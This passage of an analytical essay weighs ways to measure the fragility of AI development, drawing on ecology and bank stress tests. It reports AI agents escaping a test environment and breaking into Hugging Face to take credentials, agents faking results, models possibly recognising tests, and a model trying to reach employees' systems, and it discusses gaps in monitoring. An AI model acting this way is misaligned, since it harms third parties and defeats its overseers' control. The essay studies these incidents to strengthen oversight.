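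The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it announced that Astra had reached Critical, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3. By the time of the finding, the company considered its safeguards sufficient, so the finding did not halt anything. Part of its evidence was a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of solving a task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though Astra may have recognized some of the tests.

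### Harm during testing

The argument against the threshold is that a different model had already caused the damage. OpenAI was never going to release the prototype, so most of the safeguards for a High model did not apply to it. OpenAI had not rated it Critical either, so the framework did not require the strongest protections during development. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, it already had adequate safeguards but was not using them on the prototype.

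Several outside experts think the prototype had crossed the Critical threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, say the models seemed to meet the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if they did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Johnson acknowledged some room for dispute, because the definition covers flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the ones in this incident qualified. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions on this point. It later called Astra the first model it had placed at Critical, so the prototype that broke into another company never received that rating.

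The same critics had also questioned OpenAI's internal safeguards after GPT-5.3-Codex became the company's first model to reach the High threshold for cyberattacks in February 2026. They argued that the framework required protections against misbehavior when OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI replied that these protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one had not shown it could do. Johnson pointed out that the models in the July incident had clearly worked independently for long periods. A safeguard that applies only when a model has two capabilities will not be triggered if the estimate of either one is too low.

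The incident was far less serious than the catastrophes that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. The agents obtained credentials and some private data, but nobody was hurt, and OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot". The threshold also had some value, since it seems to have helped delay Astra until stronger protections were in place. But a threshold that mainly controls release cannot warn of danger during the tests that decide whether a model has reached it.

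Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reported that their models broke into real systems during testing. Anthropic's models did not have to break out of their test environment first, because a mistake had given them internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The count does not show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many tests ran without one or how many incidents went unnoticed. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved.

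## Measuring fragility instead of waiting for a threshold

OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on the prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and two weeks before the break-in, staff had overruled an alert. A drill could have revealed both weaknesses beforehand, even if nobody knew how well the prototype could hack. Structural indicators measure this kind of weakness. They describe how far a shock would spread through a system, or how much safety margin is left, but they don't predict when the shock will come. Similarly, credit growth and the country models of political instability are better at identifying who is vulnerable than at predicting when a crisis will happen.

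A structural indicator is useful only if people can measure it now and would know what to do when it gets worse. It also matters whether the indicator has ever predicted anything, and whether someone could improve the number without reducing the danger.

### Disturbing a system to see how it recovers

Veraart and colleagues (2012) measured slow recovery directly, whereas ecologists usually infer it from the fluctuations that weather and chance cause in a record. They grew cyanobacteria in the laboratory and gradually raised the light. A dense population shades itself, but above a critical light level the cells suffer damage and the population thins, which lets in more light and kills the rest. As the light increased, the team repeatedly made small disturbances to the population and timed its recovery, which slowed as the critical level approached. Chance still made the date of the collapse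 unpredictable, so the team suggested using recovery rates to rank systems from robust to fragile.

Suppose a lake takes seven days to recover halfway from a disturbance one summer and 14 days the next. Its recovery rate has halved. In the fold model that rate is 2√(−r), so −r has fallen to a quarter of what it was, and the lake has covered three-quarters of the distance that remained to its tipping point in the first summer. That is a good reason to reduce the fertilizer washing into the lake, although r might stay where it is for another 20 years.

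The push has to be large enough to stand out from natural variation and small enough not to cause the collapse. Nobody could responsibly run this test on an ocean current. The test also doesn't measure how often large external shocks occur.

Where experiments are impossible, knowing how the system works can make up for missing data. Lade and Gross (2011), in *A Generalized Modeling Approach*, write down which processes raise and lower a population, without choosing a formula for each. In the simplest case, deaths are proportional to the number of animals, and births roughly balance deaths. Then

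recovery rate ≈ births per animal − extra births per extra animal

Suppose three successive counts find 2,000, 1,500 and 1,250 fish, with 16,000, 13,850 and 12,200 births a year. Between the first two counts, births average 8.6 per fish, and each extra fish adds 4.3 births. The recovery rate is the difference, about 4.3 per year. Between the last two counts, the recovery rate is 9.5 − 6.6, or 2.9. Recovery has slowed by a third, which three counts are enough to show, though they are far too few to estimate a change in variance.

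These numbers are based on a model that Lade and Gross simulated. With 15 noisy observations, they found a clear signal well before the collapse. Their indicator also gave a warning in a simulated fishery, though possibly too early. The variance of the same year-end data rose only during or after the shift. They did not test the method on a real population, and it works only if the assumed structure is right. If a disease reduced births, for instance, the calculation would wrongly count the change as an effect of the smaller number of fish.

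### Bank stress tests

Regulators can't cause a crisis to see which banks would fail, so they use stress tests. They assume a recession or a market crash, estimate each bank's losses and check whether enough capital would remain. In early 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest American banks against a deeper recession than forecasters expected. They estimated that the banks could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. The government promised to supply the money if investors would not.

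The test came too late to predict the crisis, and its scenario soon proved too mild on unemployment, assuming an average of 8.9 percent in 2009 when the actual figure was 9.3 percent. But each weak bank received an amount of capital to raise and a deadline, so the next step was clear. It is hard to say how much the test itself restored confidence, because the government's promise also made the banks safer.

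The European test of 2011 did worse. In July, the European Banking Authority published results for 90 banks, eight of which had failed the test. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed easily, with a core capital ratio of 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario against a required 5 percent. In October, governments had to rescue it and break it up. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders were leaving as the euro debt crisis worsened. The test measured capital and did not simulate a loss of funding.

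A bank can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose it has assets of 100, including 15 in cash, and capital of 10. A recession that costs it 4 leaves capital of 6 against assets of 96, or 6.3 percent, so it passes. If there is instead no recession but lenders ask for 40 back, the bank pays out its cash and has to raise another 25 at once. If buyers offer 75 percent of the assets' value, it must sell 33.3 worth and loses 8.3. That leaves capital of 1.7 against assets of 51.7, or 3.2 percent, so it fails.

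A stress test therefore covers only the shocks its designers include. Banks can exploit this by moving their risks to areas where the scenario is mild. A regulator with no money to repair weak banks also has a reason to avoid a harsh scenario. AI tests have the same limitation, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they pooled their work.

An alternative is to measure the fragility of a whole banking sector from its accounts. Casu, Clare and Saleh (2016), in *FLEWS*, tried to forecast "near-crises" in 30 countries between 1980 and 2007 instead of waiting for full crises. They found clear signals of fragility from 2004. But their definition of a near-crisis includes any year in which the sector's capital ratio moves by more than half a percentage point in either direction, so a banking sector that raised capital because of a stress test could count as fragile. The results also depend heavily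 on the cutoffs. With the main cutoffs, 27 percent of the country-years were near-crises, and with cutoffs a fifth as large, 59 percent were. Germany had no near-crises in the whole period, yet its government had to rescue the lender Hypo Real Estate in 2008.

### How much work depends on the model

The first candidate measure of fragility for AI is dependence, or how much of a company's work relies on its models. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of this work deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

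Greater dependence on a model makes two kinds of shock worse. A hidden flaw can affect all the work the model leads, and switching the model off interrupts all of that work. People are also less willing to act on an alarm when stopping the model is more disruptive. Suppose an alarm warns of a possible $100 million loss. If stopping the model costs $1 million, stopping is worthwhile when the loss is more than 1 percent likely. If dependence has raised that cost to $26 million, the loss has to be more than 26 percent likely.

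A single percentage does not show where the dependence lies. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defense against other models. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 percent of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 percent of attacks get past both. If both rely on the same model and share its blind spots, up to 10 percent do, even though each safeguard still misses only 10 percent on its own.

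Anthropic's figure is easy to update, but it relies on ratings by the company's own models, and "led" is open to interpretation. A company could lower its score by having an employee approve every research plan without reading it. Switching a model off for a day and recording which work stops would be harder to game. OpenAI went through something similar after the Hugging Face incident, when it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, but had to examine the other workloads one by one before resuming them.

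Dependence is worth measuring often because it has changed quickly, although nobody has yet shown that high dependence leads to accidents. The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, the longest interval Anthropic allows between its risk reports. If the share gets too high, the company can keep people or a different model in charge of the most sensitive work, especially the safeguards.

### Time to harm and time to stop

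A second group of measures concerns how quickly a company could notice and stop a dangerous model. The safety margin is

time to harm − (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

OpenAI has published enough figures for a rough calculation. Since August 2026, detectors have inspected a model's internal activity at every token and passed anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging the activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. In November, OpenAI described further safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research jobs stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

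| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor picks out the activity | 10 minutes | Assumption |
| Staff receive an alert | 30 minutes | OpenAI's target |
| Staff decide | 30 minutes | OpenAI's limit |
| Output stops | 35 seconds | OpenAI's system |
| Total | About 71 minutes | |

The company would have almost 23 hours to spare if an attack took 24 hours, as a slow break-in might, but would be 11 minutes late if it took one hour. Stopping the output instantly would save only 35 seconds. Pausing as soon as the alert arrives, and letting staff decide afterward whether to resume, would save half an hour and stop the one-hour attack with 19 minutes to spare. OpenAI already does this in one case, halting a job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

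The margin also shrinks as models get faster. If attack time started at 24 hours and halved every four months, it would fall below 71 minutes after about a year and a half. A company can anticipate this and shorten its response time before then, which is harder with a threshold that depends on one test result.

However, speed helps only with activity that the monitor covers and recognizes. If a monitor covers 90 percent of dangerous activity and recognizes 90 percent of what it covers, and staff respond correctly to 80 percent of the alerts, the company stops at most about 65 percent of that activity. OpenAI's 30-minute target excludes the time before its system detects the activity, so a monitor that detected nothing would have no late alerts.

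A high coverage figure can also mislead, because a company could monitor 99 percent of its models' output and leave out the 1 percent that comes from hacking tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model whose capabilities are underestimated could still be exempt.

Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. This is manageable because most activity gets only the lightest check. If that check used 5 percent as much computing power as the activity itself, and a full investigation used 100 percent, a company could check all activity and fully investigate 15 percent of it within the same total.

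OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which a model had taken actions it should not have, to find out how much a monitor misses. The new monitoring caught considerably more of these than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, a model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. Outsiders might rate that as more serious, so the severity ratings need checking too.

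Companies could also plant harmless violations without telling the staff on duty, and time the response. This would measure the whole chain, including whether people overrule a correct alert. Even after 20 successes in 20 drills, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent, so the drills would have to continue. Of the candidate measures for AI, these have the strongest claim to have identified a real weakness. The gap in OpenAI's monitoring existed before the July break-in, and a coverage audit would have found it. But this is known only in hindsight, and many companies may have had similar gaps without an incident.

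### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can learn from them sooner. At OpenAI, the warnings of May and June came before any agent broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for policies that use lessons from such incidents to improve monitoring and incident response.

The number of reported incidents, such as METR's 44, is a poor measure of danger because it depends on how many incidents are noticed, and a company could keep a clean record by not looking for them. Suppose a company has 40 incidents in one year and notices 20 percent of them, so it reports eight. The next year it has 30 and notices 60 percent, so it reports 18. Its record looks more than twice as bad, although it had fewer incidents and missed only 12, down from 32.

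Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, and it might also help estimate how many incidents monitors miss. Suppose one monitor finds 20 incidents and a second, working independently, finds 15, including ten that the first also found. The second monitor has found half of the first monitor's incidents. If it has also found half of all incidents, its 15 are half the total, which is 30. Together the monitors found 25, so about five escaped both. If both tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents, the true number is higher.

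It is harder for a company to make the delay before anyone notices an incident look shorter just by reporting less. OpenAI took eight or nine days to notice the July break-in, and Hugging Face noticed it first. A company could report the typical delay, the longest delay and how often an outsider noticed first. If delays grow, it should improve its monitoring or run fewer risky tests at once. This only works if the logs survive. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 call for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

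### Making developers argue that a model is safe

With a capability threshold, development normally continues unless a test suggests danger. A safety case reverses the burden of proof, so development stops unless the company can show that continuing is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing a model as well as releasing it.

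The two rules lead to different decisions when the evidence is weak. If a test provides almost no information about a model, a threshold lets the company continue, whereas a safety case should fail. A company required to make a safety case would therefore have a reason to improve its tests, instead of benefiting from bad ones.

OpenAI's guidelines would apply this to training its most advanced models. As 卜 describes them, the team responsible for a training run has to explain how it trained the model to behave well and how it will contain and monitor it. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in this argument, and the team has to respond. The reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If a serious alert goes unacknowledged for too long, training pauses automatically. If someone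 finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

These rules address several of the failures that preceded the July break-in. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants to continue. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

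A safety case is difficult to make partly because it often has to argue from the absence of accidents. If a model completes n independent runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean runs, the rate could be 0.3 percent, which would mean 3,000 incidents in the next million runs. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or 6 million if the monitor detects only half of all incidents. The runs also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it recognizes a test. Much of this evidence no longer applies when a new model arrives a few weeks later.

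Experienced engineers have made this mistake too. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009), found that the safety case was full of errors and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

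A safety case also has to specify what it covers. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, and that any risk outside it may get no attention. In July, a safety case for the test environment alone might have left out the shared services around it and every company the agents could reach through them. Engineers also usually specify the operating conditions and concentrate on the system's intended use, but an AI developer has to consider deliberate misuse and a model that looks for a way around its restrictions. Long argues that applying the usual methods to highly capable AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems.

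That is a strong reason not to treat a completed safety case as proof, but a weaker reason to return to thresholds, because they depend on many of the same assumptions and don't require anyone to write them down.

### A limit on general capability

The last candidate, perplexity, does not measure fragility by itself, but some of its supporters want to use it to preserve a safety margin. It is another way of stating the pretraining loss that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to track. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss is −ln p and its perplexity is 1/p. For a longer text, researchers average the loss over the tokens.

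| Average loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.76 (models begin to solve open mathematical problems) | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.69 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says companies may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable. He therefore wants companies to wait at a common limit until they have, for example, a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

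This approach is attractive because nobody has to name the dangerous ability in advance. OpenAI developed the idea in a further proposal on November 30, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the proposal did not specify the first limit or the evidence a company would need to pass it. The general response is clear, but a company could not yet apply it to a particular model.

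Companies can already measure perplexity, but they can't compare their figures directly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other divides it into 180, its average is 0.65, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem if every company used the same text. Ivanov corrected for these differences among downloadable models and found that the main result held whether the text was web text, code or other material.

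Gaming is a more serious problem. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, a model could always give a 10 percent probability to a token that never appears, and reduce every other probability by a tenth. Its loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, from 0.69 to about 0.80, safely away from the limit. The most likely token would usually stay the same. An auditor could easily detect this trick, but subtler ones might be harder to find.

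Perplexity has a mixed record as a predictor. Kaplan acknowledges that researchers use it successfully to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the newer model was far more capable. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show the least a model can do, not the most. Ordinary capability tests have the same limitation, so adding perplexity to them does not rule out a hidden ability.

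Kaplan has some reason to worry that such a limit would push companies toward riskier reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became harder to control. But Ivanov argues that even halving the speed of progress would be better than nothing, and might be the right amount.

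Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would check the figures. The last two measures come close to measuring detection and dependence, and could also make a perplexity limit more precise. For instance, companies might agree to cross the limit only if auditors had shown, in unannounced drills, that staff could stop the current model before it did harm.

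| Indicator | Can people measure it now? | How could someone game it? | Has it predicted anything? | What should follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from small disturbances | In laboratories and some lakes | By testing on a favorable day | Approach to collapse in experiments, but not the date | Reduce the pressure on the system |
| Bank stress test | Yes | By choosing a mild scenario | Mixed; it missed Dexia | Raise capital or secure longer funding |
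| Dependence on AI | Roughly, with the company's own ratings | By having people approve work they have not read | Not yet | Keep people or other models in charge of critical work |
| Detection and stopping | Yes, with drills | By leaving risky work out of the total | A gap preceded the July break-in | Pause unmonitored work and shorten the slowest step |
| Near misses | Partly | By not looking | Warnings preceded the July break-in | Investigate, then search for the same fault elsewhere |
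| Safety case | Only in part | By choosing convenient assumptions or friendly reviewers | Not for AI | Do not start or continue the run |
| Perplexity limit | Yes, but not yet comparably | By raising the loss artificially or relying on later training | General progress, but not particular abilities | Wait until monitoring improves |
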